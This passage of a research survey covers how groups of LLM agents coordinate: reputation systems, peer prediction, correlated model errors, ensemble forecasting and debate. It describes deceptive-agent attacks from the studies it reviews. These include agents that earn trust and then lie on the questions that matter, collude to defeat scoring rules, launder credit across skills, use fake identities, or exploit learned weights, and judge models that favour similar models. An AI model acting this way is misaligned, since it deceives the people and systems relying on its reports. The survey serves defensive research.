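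*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each agent keeps its own count of good and bad messages instead of relying on a common list. The agent checks the messages it receives, and older ones gradually count for less. It can also ask other agents for their counts, but it ignores any that differ too much from its own unless they come from an agent that has already earned its trust.

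Suppose an agent has received eight good messages and two bad ones from a peer, and a witness reports two good and eight bad. By the system's measure, the two accounts differ by about 2.9 standard deviations, so the agent would probably ignore the witness. This protects the peer from slander, but it can also lead the agent to ignore a true warning from a witness whom the peer has cheated.

Li and colleagues tested the system on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with five agents, three of them instructed to mislead. The group answered 83.0% of the questions correctly with reputations and 33.3% without them. However, all the agents ran on the same model, which answers 81.7% of these questions correctly on its own. Honest agents could therefore spot most false messages from their own knowledge, and the group did about as well as one honest agent that ignored the others. The companies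 in the bicycle case cannot check each other this way, because each has different evidence.

### Weight for agreement when nobody knows the truth

Some questions never get a verified answer. For these, *Eliciting Informative Feedback: The Peer-Prediction Method* (Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes scoring agents against each other, rewarding an agent if its report helps to predict what another agent reports.

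Suppose a batch of batteries is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Two agents each examine a battery from it, and each examination is right two times in three. An agent that sees a fault should think the other has a 5/9 chance of seeing one, and an agent that sees none should put that chance at 4/9. Each agent reports only whether it saw a fault. The scoring rule converts that report into the corresponding forecast and compares the forecast with the other agent's report.

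If the other agent is honest, an agent's expected squared error is 0.247 if it is also honest and 0.259 if it reports the opposite of what it saw, so honesty is slightly better. But if both agents always report a fault without looking, each has an error of (1 − 5/9)², or 0.198, so they do better by coordinating their answers than by being honest.

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, Dražen Prelec (2004) asked each participant to answer a question and predict how the others would answer. The score rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 40% of agents answer "faulty" and the group's typical prediction was 25%, that answer earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while "sound" earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The idea is that people who hold a true but unpopular belief tend to know that it is unpopular.

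This method removes the reward for unanimous empty answers, because an answer that everybody gives and everybody predicts earns ln(1/1) = 0. Agents can still defeat it by coordinating. If they all agree to swap "faulty" and "sound" in both their answers and their predictions, every score stays the same. A group can also make its answer look surprisingly common by giving it while predicting that few others will.

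Later versions of peer prediction use many questions and subtract the agreement that would occur between answers to unrelated questions, so always giving the same answer earns nothing. But agents can still coordinate on something they can all see, for example by answering "faulty" whenever the serial number is even. Copies of one model might do this by accident, because they tend to react to the same irrelevant details.

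### How attackers gain weight

The easiest way to attack a rating system is to create false identities and use them to rate oneself highly. Ratings in ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents, show signs of this manipulation. John Douceur named the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, for example that all participants have about equal computing resources and the group can test them all at once.

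An agent with a bad record can also leave and return under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick (2001) showed that groups can deter this by distrusting newcomers until they have proved themselves, but this also penalizes honest newcomers. An agent with a bad record gains by starting again if newcomers get more weight than it has. Li and colleagues start every agent at 50%, so an agent that misbehaved in three quarters of its messages would benefit from a new name.

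Another attack is to behave well until cheating is worthwhile. The guarantee for track records offers little protection because it covers only the average. A limit of 0.034 per question allows a total of 34 over 1,000 questions, enough for more than 30 completely wrong answers where the best source was completely right. An attacker would save those for the questions that matter most. For example, the manufacturer's agent could report honestly on hundreds of trivial faults and lie about the one that would trigger a recall.

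*Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) works out which reputation rules can resist false identities. A rule is sybilproof if no agent can raise its reputation by creating such identities. A rule is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the agents are. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule is sybilproof, except trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score.

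In the proof, an attacker creates one false identity for every member of the network and copies all the members' ratings of each other onto the false identities. A symmetric rule must give each copy the same score as the original, so one of the attacker's identities ties with the most trusted agent.

Rules that calculate trust along paths from a fixed starting point can be sybilproof under certain conditions, because no path leads to a copy of the network made of fake identities if no honest agent trusts any of them. The starting point can be a list of pre-trusted members, but this brings back a small centre. Each agent can instead use itself as the starting point. This needs no centre, but different agents will trust different sources, so the group has no common set of weights.

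### Checking the answer as well as the record

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed *MiniRep* to counter agents that build up trust and then abuse it. The system combines agents' answers after a debate, and it checks each answer before setting how much the agent's record should count. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and another small network checks for signs of manipulation. If they flag an answer, MiniRep cuts its weight to less than a ten-thousandth, however good the agent's record is. It also limits the influence of copies of the same model, so three copies with equal weights together get at most 1.11 times the weight of one.

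An agent's record also falls faster than it recovers. In MiniRep's measure of recent quality, a new answer gets 30% of the weight if it is worse than the current value, and 8% otherwise. After one bad answer, an agent needs about eight answers at its old standard to make up half of the drop. The rule also penalises honest agents that have bad luck.

In the tests, ten agents drawn from seven language models answered 100 questions in each of three fields: competition mathematics, programming and recognising emotions in text. Three of the agents were attackers. Zhang and colleagues varied the mix of models, which agents were corrupt, and the attackers' tactic, which gave 112 combinations per field. In some combinations the attackers agreed on a wrong answer, and in others they changed one arithmetic step or one boundary value in an honest solution. In two of the tactics, the attackers began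 with 30 honest answers. In one of these, the adaptive tactic, they then chose who should lie based on MiniRep's current state.

The table compares MiniRep with three other rules. Beta reputation weights each agent by the share of its past work that was good. The table's version of EigenTrust had no pre-trusted members and used the system's own quality scores instead of the agents' ratings.

| Rule | Mathematics, no attack | Mathematics, attack | Programming, no attack | Programming, attack |
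|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 59.25% | 43.75% | 79.50% | 51.75% |
| EigenTrust | 56.00% | 42.01% | 76.50% | 77.92% |
| Beta reputation | 55.25% | 54.37% | 76.75% | 73.87% |
| MiniRep | 66.75% | 61.95% | 77.75% | 78.15% |

Even a simple record helps a great deal. In programming, attacks lowered the score of equal voting by almost 28 points and that of Beta reputation by about 3. In mathematics, MiniRep beat the best of the other rules by 7.5 points without an attack and by 7.6 points with one, so most of its lead seems to come from picking better answers rather than from resisting attackers. Beta reputation lost fewer points to the attacks than MiniRep did. The other rules also received the small model's quality scores, but only afterwards, to update their weights.

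Zhang and colleagues report detailed results against attackers that built up trust before attacking, for programming with one mix of models. MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight conditions, tied in two and lost in one. Its gains were one to three programs out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

The conditions also favoured MiniRep. Its small models had trained on examples of five of the seven tactics, including both tactics that begin with honest answers. It could flag at most 30% of the agents in each round, exactly the share that were attackers, and it had information about which agents ran on the same model. The agents answered once, without debate, and each rule combined the same stored answers, so the attackers had no chance to persuade other agents. The results support checking current work where a small model can judge it, as in mathematics, but a small model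 could not verify whether the March cells passed a test.

### Credit earned in one skill and spent in another

Anyone who relies on a single reputation score assumes that an agent that is good at one kind of task is good at others. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) examined this assumption using public records of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Different agents did best at phone tasks, payments and music. The best single agent would have solved 48.8% of all tasks, while using the best agent for each app would have solved 54.2%. Both figures depend on picking the winners with hindsight, and with about 24 tasks per app, some of the apparent specialists may just have been lucky.

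Because records for a single skill are often short, Xia and Wang's estimate also includes results from related skills, at a lower weight. Suppose an agent averaged 0.5 on 2 phone tasks and 0.9 on 20 note-taking tasks, and each note-taking task counts a tenth as much as a phone task. Its estimated skill with phones is (2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.9) / (2 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.70. In simulations where each agent had only one task per skill, including related skills reduced the loss from choosing the wrong agent by about 40%.

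It also lets an attacker move credit between skills. An agent that has never done a phone task but has completed one note-taking task perfectly gets a score of (0.1 × 1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 1. The 0.1 discount cancels out, so one easy success puts the agent ahead of every honest agent with an imperfect record. When Xia and Wang added such an attacker to the AppWorld data, it captured the phone tasks. The skill gap between the chosen agent and the best available one rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

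Limiting the number of easy tasks does not help, because that number cancels out too. Borrowing only between skills that are correlated in the data did not help either. Note-taking and phone skills have a correlation of 0.86 among honest agents, so the attacker's record looked relevant. The only defence that worked was to allow no borrowing for agents that had never tried the skill in question, which reduced the shortfall to 0.

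An attacker can get round this defence by trying one phone task and failing. In the experiment, it then had to complete 64 note-taking tasks perfectly to take over, which gave it an estimate of 6.4 / 7.4 = 0.86. With two or more failures, 64 easy tasks were not enough. But the attacker can choose to fail only once, so the defence raises the number of easy tasks it needs from one to at most 64. A longer minimum record would raise that number further but would also keep honest newcomers out for longer.

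*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each skill, so that an agent can't use a reputation earned in one skill to win trust in another. Each record also notes how thoroughly someone checked the work. In the paper's example, an agent with 500 completed debugging tasks and 10 security audits checked by automated scanners loses a security job to an agent with 30 audits reviewed by experts. In the bicycle case, the manufacturer's agent could not use an excellent record on delivery dates to support a claim about fire safety. The paper presents a design without experiments, and colluding reviewers could still inflate a record.

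### Ratings based on payments

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derived ratings from payments, which made false ratings expensive. In *Anduin*, they studied x402, a system AI agents use to pay for online services. Their data cover 66 million payments over 157 days in 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a typical payment of one cent. The team works at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital currency used for most of these payments, so it has an interest in the payments being useful.

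Anduin rates a service from the point of view of one buyer. It starts with the providers the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and follows those customers' payments to services the buyer has not tried. In the basic version, each path counts for as much as its smallest payment. If the buyer paid a provider $4, and another customer paid that provider $8 and a new service $8, the new service gets a rating of $4. The most successful version multiplies the buyer's payment to a provider by the number of that provider's other customers who also pay the new service, so more customers can raise the rating.

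An attacker can create any number of fake buyers that pay its own service, and it loses only the transaction fees. But to connect these fake buyers to a real buyer, it has to pay providers that the real buyer uses, and it does not get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's rating cannot exceed what it has paid those providers, however many identities it creates.

The ratings were tested on 813 buyers that later paid a new provider. The table shows how often each rule ranked that provider first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to get its own service ranked first, or in the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

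| Rule | Ranked the next provider first | Cost of the top rank | Cost of the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all buyers of a service | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Count buyers that share a provider with this buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, most successful version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicted purchases about as well as counting buyers with a provider in common, but its top rank cost 23 times as much to capture. That cost, $8,259, is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. Counting all buyers predicted purchases badly, and it looks safest at the top rank only because one service was far ahead of the rest.

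Whether 20% is enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A real manufacturer trying to avoid a recall could easily afford $8,259. Attacking a single buyer can also be much cheaper relative to what that buyer has spent. Reaching the top rank for the biggest spender cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. The 813 buyers were fewer than 1% of those in the data, because most made no further payments in the following month or bought nothing new.

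The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays, and that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's service. A provider that serves customers well for a month and then cheats violates both conditions. A payment shows that someone bought a service, but not whether it was any good. The test measured whether Anduin could predict the next purchase, so it does not show whether the highly rated services gave accurate answers.

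### What the defences cost

Deposits and fees can keep out honest agents as well as attackers. Tomašev and colleagues would require deposits, and so would Chishti and colleagues, who would ask for more from agents with a thin record. The manufacturer could easily afford a $50,000 deposit, but the repair firm, which has the photographs of the scorched connectors, might not. Paying a third party to evaluate each job makes sense for a security audit but not for small purchases. Ramji and colleagues give $1 as an example of a minimum charge, which is a hundred times the typical payment in their data.

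Identity checks make it harder to create false or new identities. But an agent whose operator is known can still make false reports, and the checks would expose an employee of the manufacturer who wanted to report the fault anonymously. Somebody also has to issue the credentials and decide which ones count.

Distrusting newcomers keeps sources from escaping a bad record by changing names, but it can also lead a group to discount evidence it lacks. If a fire brigade joins the discussion with proof that the cells caused a fire, it has no record and so starts with the same weight as a liar under a new name. With Anduin, a new service has no rating until a buyer with a provider in common has paid for it. Chishti and colleagues suggest that newcomers could prove themselves on demonstration tasks, though an attacker could do the same.

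Other defences bring back some central control. Somebody has to choose EigenTrust's pre-trusted members and keep MiniRep's list of which agents share a model. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers at random so that agents cannot pick friendly ones, but somebody has to run the draw.

The four companies in the bicycle case already know each other, so false identities are a minor problem. However, the companies have few resolved questions from which to learn whom to trust. They can partly avoid this difficulty by asking for evidence that others can verify. Xia and Wang point out that when anyone can verify a record, it does not matter who passed it on. If the repair firm's agent sends a serial number and lets the insurer inspect the connector, the insurer does not need to trust the repair firm much. Reputation matters most for claims that nobody can check, and a track record is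 also hardest to build for those claims.

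## Measurements: what many separate AI answers add up to

A group that weights its members by their track records can still be wrong if the members make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure how often models do this by giving many of them the same questions separately and then combining the answers. Because no model has access to another's answers, any shared mistakes must come from the models or the questions rather than from conversation between the models.

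This design cannot show whether discussion would have corrected the mistakes or spread them. It also doesn't test the pooling of private evidence, because every model gets only the same question. Four agents that each have a different company's files probably make more varied errors than fifteen models that answer the same questions. The measurements are therefore most informative about the part of an agent's judgment that comes from its training, such as how it interprets a photograph of a scorched connector.

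### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for counting votes in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter is right with the same probability p, and the voters' errors are independent. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, that chance approaches zero.

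If each voter is right with probability p = 60%, a majority of 15 voters is right 79% of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 98%. Adding two voters to a group with an odd number of members changes the verdict only if it was decided by a single vote and both new voters oppose it. Such a change is p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one, or 1.5 times when p is 60%, so larger groups are right more often. The calculation multiplies the voters' separate probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent.

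Models' errors can be linked even if no model influences another, because some questions mislead most of them. Suppose three quarters of the questions are easy and the rest are misleading, and each model is right 95% of the time on the easy ones and 35% of the time on the misleading ones. Each model is right 80% of the time overall. The majority vote of a very large group would be right on all the easy questions and wrong on all the misleading ones, so it would be right only 75% of the time, less often than any single model.

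### How many independent answers a group is worth

If agents report numbers and the group averages them, the gain depends on r, the correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Suppose n agents have errors with the same variance s², and every pair has the same r. The error of their average then has a variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent agents would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the group's effective number:

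m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In repeated averaging, the effective number fell because some agents had more influence than others. Here all agents have equal influence, and the number falls because their errors overlap.

| Error correlation r | 3 models | 15 models | 1,000 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
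| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

A group of models is worth at most 1/r independent ones, where r is the correlation between the models. With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen models are worth fewer than two independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise the group above two. Three models with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than a thousand with a correlation of 0.5.

### Models that make the same mistakes

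*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on average 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. These rates are not the r in the formula, which also depends on how often two models fail on the same questions.

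Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the 71-model leaderboard, the team's regression estimates that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rises to about 74%. Different brand names are not a reliable sign of independence either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

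Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right on 64% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities each model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar. By this measure too, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more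 capable.

Part of that trend may come from the questions. If an answer key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and such questions make up a growing share of the recorded errors as models improve. Questions with one especially plausible wrong option have a similar effect. Faulty keys only distort the researchers' measurements, but plausible wrong options can also lead a group of models to vote for the wrong answer.

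Shared mistakes also weaken the compromise in which a hub only checks contributions. When one model grades another without an answer key, it accepts any mistake it would have made itself. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model to be right 67% of the time. But the small Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 41% against the Llama model's 51%. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the team adjusted for accuracy. Using a checker from another vendor therefore helps only to the extent that its model makes different mistakes.

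### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), tests more recent models on Colombian law instead of the usual American exams. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%.

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, voting beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten points better than the average model, which scored 74.6%. Their conclusion that voting does not help is too harsh, because a group that doesn't know which member is best would gain from it. But if fifteen models of that average accuracy had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Shared errors removed most of the gain predicted by Condorcet's theorem. When models failed on a question,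 they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure is somewhat too high if it includes questions that only one model missed, because a single wrong answer counts as 100% agreement.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the collective "knows" the answer. The figure proves little, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. A group needs a way to recognise the right answer, and random guesses don't provide one.

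Some of the shared failures came from missing information rather than from training. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution whose text the models had not received, and another depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for them to know. Adding more models of the same kind would not have helped, but a single agent with the relevant document might have.

### Thirty estimates worth little more than one

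Numerical estimates test the effective number more directly, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They collected 2.5 million answers and measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer 100 times too high has an error of 2.

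Each answer's error is the model's average error on that question plus the answer's deviation from that average. Suppose the true value is 10,000 and three runs of one model give about 800,000, 1,000,000 and 1,250,000. Each run is roughly 100 times too high, but the highest is only about 1.6 times the lowest. Averaging the runs reduces the scatter between them but leaves the answer about 100 times too high.

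The real models behaved much like this. Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers from copies of one model were equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. For answers from different models the correlation was 0.591, which would make 30 answers equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Averaging the answers of 30 copies gave a median error reduction of 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had scattered around the truth on every question, the same averaging would have cut the error by 74% to 79%.

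Fortuna and Bertalanič checked two possible explanations for the shared error. All the models pulled their estimates towards a middle value of roughly a million, so they overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This tendency explained only about 17% of the variation in a model's average error from question to question. An audit also flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the answer key, but removing them hardly changed the shared error. The models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar texts, but the experiment can't confirm this.

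Making the copies answer more randomly barely changed the team's error. Mixing different models helped more. Across 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, a mixture's error was typically about 6% lower than the average error of single-model teams built from each of its members. Yet no mixture significantly beat a team of only the most accurate model. In mixtures of five, the error depended almost entirely on how accurate the members were, and hardly at all on how closely their errors were correlated.

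The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and ran with extended reasoning switched off. Models that reason at length might share less of their error, or they might share more, since capable models tend to make similar errors. Averaging helps more when a model's answers vary widely. On a set of only 15 questions about objects in containers, one model's team of 30 cut its error by 22%, though the median reduction across models was 2%.

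### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting avoids the problem of a faulty answer key because events settle the question, but a model may already have read about the outcome. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested fifteen models on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. One question was whether the Doomsday Clock would stand at 60 seconds or less to midnight by the end of January 2026. The models ranged from small ones that run on a local computer to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and each gave a probability without searching the internet.

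Only 94 of the original 208 questions were resolved after every model's training data ended. The average of the small local models had a Brier score 36% worse than the average of the large commercial models on the full set, but only 9% worse on those 94. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Much of the large models' apparent forecasting skill on the full set was probably memory of outcomes in their training data.

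| Method, 94 clean questions | Brier score | On the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Always say 50% | 0.250 | – |
| Average of 15 models | 0.313 | 51.1% |
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 | – |
| Small neural network | 0.264 | 60.6% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 57.4% |

The plain average and each of the 15 models did worse than always answering 50%. The models were often confident and wrong, and averaging could not cancel errors in the same direction.

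Logistic regression did better than every individual model and every simple average. It multiplies each model's probability by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Douven fitted the weights on 160 older questions and applied them to the 94 new ones. The resulting score of 0.241 is still only slightly better than the score from always saying 50%.

Much of the improvement may have come from making less confident forecasts. Moving every forecast to 50% would have lowered the score from 0.313 to 0.250, seven eighths of the gain that logistic regression achieved. Logistic regression beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so it must have gained mainly by avoiding some very bad forecasts. But lower confidence cannot explain everything, because pulling all forecasts towards 50% would not change their order. Given one statement that turned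 out true and one that turned out false, the learned weights gave the true one the higher probability 63% of the time, while the plain average did no better than chance.

Douven then asked which models received large weights. A model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were from those of the other models (0.48), but hardly at all with its accuracy (−0.08). This suggests that the method exploited differences between the models' mistakes instead of favouring the most accurate models. But with only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The weights were also fitted on the questions whose outcomes some models might have memorised, so they may partly reflect memorisation.

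Nine of the fifteen models had negative weights, so a higher probability from any of them lowered the group's forecast. Douven searched for simple formulas that imitate the neural network and found one that used only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's probabilities. If Gemini Pro gives 90% and Claude Haiku gives 60%, the formula gives 57%. It scored 0.243 on the clean questions, nearly as well as logistic regression with all 15 models. But it can only produce cautious forecasts, between 27% and 73%.

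These results seem to conflict with those of Fortuna and Bertalanič, whose mixtures' performance depended on the members' accuracy and hardly on their independence. This is probably because their mixtures gave every answer equal weight, whereas logistic regression can subtract one model's bias from another's. Learning such weights takes many resolved questions. The four companies in the bicycle case don't have enough, so they would do better to choose accurate agents. A group that uses learned weights also has to trust its members not to exploit them, because an agent that knows its weight is negative can raise the group's forecast by reporting a lower number.

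#### The comparison with human traders

People trading on the same site did much better than the models. On the original 208 questions, the market's closing price had a Brier score of 0.098, while the average of the models scored 0.266. Closing prices reflect news that the models could not have seen, so Douven also compared each model with the market price on the date when its training data ended. The models' scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. The average of all the models, compared with the market price in August 2025, had a score 2.0 times as high.

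That last comparison is less fair than it looks. By August 2025, about 156 of the 208 markets had already closed, so their "matched" price was the closing price. The average also included models whose training data ended years earlier. GPT-5.4, whose data ended in September 2024, offers a better test because only 27 of the markets had closed by then. It scored 0.347 against the market's 0.204. Leaked outcomes can only have helped the models, so the true gap may be wider. But traders choose questions they know something about, can look things up, and see each other's bets. The models could not share information, so the comparison doesn't show that a human forecasts better than a model under the same conditions.

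An earlier result had looked more favourable. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions from a live tournament and, by Douven's account, found no significant difference from a crowd of 925 people. The models could not have seen the answers in training, because the events had not happened yet. But 31 questions are too few to rule out a considerable difference, and the volunteers gave their forecasts separately, as the models did. The study made crowds of language models a serious subject, but it is now mostly of historical interest because its models have long since been replaced.

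### Weighing reasons instead of counting answers

A majority can share a mistake, so a group might do better to examine the reasoning behind each answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. The system breaks each agent's solution into steps and merges matching steps into a tree that branches where the solutions diverge. At each fork, a separate model, the auditor, reads the steps leading up to it and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. In one problem about ordering pizza, the auditor rejected one branch because it mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes and another because it added a person, Kate, who wasn't in the problem.

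Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on cases with known answers so that it would not simply follow the majority. On four sets of mathematics and general knowledge questions, the system beat majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average. The table shows how often each method was right when the majority was right, and when the majority was wrong but at least one agent had the right answer.

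| Method | School maths, majority right | School maths, only a minority right | Competition maths, majority right | Competition maths, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary model as judge | 90% | 7% | 83% | 73% |
| Auditor | 97% | 65% | 92% | 82% |

The auditor sometimes overturns a correct majority, so it helps overall only if correct minorities are common enough. On school maths, they need to be about 4% as common as correct majorities, and on competition maths about 10%. The advantage shrinks as the agents improve. With the strongest model tested, which had 7 billion parameters, the gain on school maths was only 0.4 to 0.7 points. The agents had also exchanged messages before the audit, so their answers were not fully separate.

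Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that an audit can't help if every agent follows the same wrong reasoning. The studies of shared error make this the most worrying case. The auditor is also a hub, since a single model decides which branch survives.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, try to get a more independent opinion from the same model by reversing the question. An agent normally reasons forwards from the evidence to a cause. Their system also reasons backwards, by estimating how likely the evidence would be under each possible cause and applying Bayes' theorem. In the bicycle case, a forward question would be "What do these six fires suggest?" and a backward question would be "If the cells were faulty, how likely would six such fires be?" If the prior probability of faulty cells is 20% and the fires are five times as likely with faulty cells as without them,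 the backward estimate is 56%.

The system gives more weight to agents whose forward estimates are close to the backward estimate. It then takes a logarithmic average of the agents' weighted estimate, which gets a weight of 0.8, and the backward estimate, which gets 0.2. If the agents' weighted estimate is 80%, the final answer is 76%.

Chen and colleagues tested this on invented patient cases with 49 possible diagnoses. Five agents, all the same model with different prompts, each made a diagnosis. When the agents disagreed, the combined method's accuracy was 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points higher than that of the best of seven voting rules, depending on the model. Across all cases, the gain was 0.6 to 1.6 points.

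The backward estimates were usually less accurate than the agents' average, but they made different mistakes. When the most popular diagnosis and the backward estimate were both wrong, they named the same disease 20% to 41% of the time, compared with 59% to 77% for another forward answer from outside the group. Random guesses would also rarely match the group's mistake, so a low match rate alone doesn't show that the backward estimates were useful. Replacing the backward estimate with the more accurate forward answer made the combined result worse with every model, which is better evidence. As in Douven's study, a less accurate source was useful because it made different mistakes.

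The method needs a fixed list of possible causes and considers only those the forward agents have already proposed. If all five agents miss the right diagnosis, the backward check cannot recover it. Every agent also saw the same patient file. In the bicycle case, no agent could see the pattern in its own files, so an auditor would have no correct minority to find.

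## Experiments: honest groups of AI systems that talk

An auditor can only choose between answers that agents have already given. Agents that talk could do better, because they can combine one agent's serial numbers with another's production dates to reach an answer that neither had. But honest agents don't always gain from talking, because they may have nothing new to tell each other, or they may know something useful and never mention it.

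### Debate between agents with the same information

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the usual form of debate between language models in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and answer again, typically for a few rounds. A majority vote then decides the group's answer. If the group beats a single agent, the improvement could come from the debate or from the vote alone.

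In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the two separately. They gave five copies of a small model questions from seven test sets, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. The table shows average accuracy over all seven.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.9% |
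| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting alone accounted for the entire gain over a single agent, and debating first reduced that gain. But the Qwen average depends heavily on the arithmetic test set, where the vote was right 99% of the time and peer-to-peer debate lowered this to 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. On the other six test sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and two rounds of peer-to-peer debate averaged 73.4%, so debate made almost no difference. With the Llama model, the vote was still about 2.5 points ahead on those six.

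Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for each agent that gave that answer, including itself. Suppose five agents each have a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each answers correctly 60% of the time. On average, three give the right answer and two give the wrong one. Each agent's counts then become 9 and 6, so its chance of answering correctly is still 60%.

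In a lucky round, the agent might see five right answers, raising its belief in the right answer to 11/15, or 73%. In an unlucky one, it might see only one, and its belief would fall to 7/15, or 47%. These changes cancel out on average, so the agent's expected belief after a round equals its belief before. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. This holds whenever the agents it hears from have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as it does.

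In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round. But the agents react to the same set of answers, so their errors become more alike and fewer of them cancel out in a vote. This would explain how debate can make a group's vote less accurate without making its average member less accurate.

The agents found right answers during debate but often abandoned them. Choi and colleagues tested this by making any agent that found the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, the Qwen group's average accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% in an ordinary debate. This method is impractical because it requires knowing the answer. When agents instead kept any answer that matched the majority, accuracy reached 76% at best, about the same as a vote.

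The model assumes that agents learn only how many others chose each answer, not why. This simplification is reasonable when five copies of one AI model read the same question. It fails when the agents have different evidence, because a single message can then change what everybody knows. For example, an agent should reconsider its answer when it learns that all six burnt bicycles left the factory after March, even if every other agent has so far answered "sound".

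### Hidden profiles

The social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised the hidden profile in 1985 to study this situation in people. In this task, the facts that the whole group knows favour a wrong option, and the members can identify the right one only by combining their private facts. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

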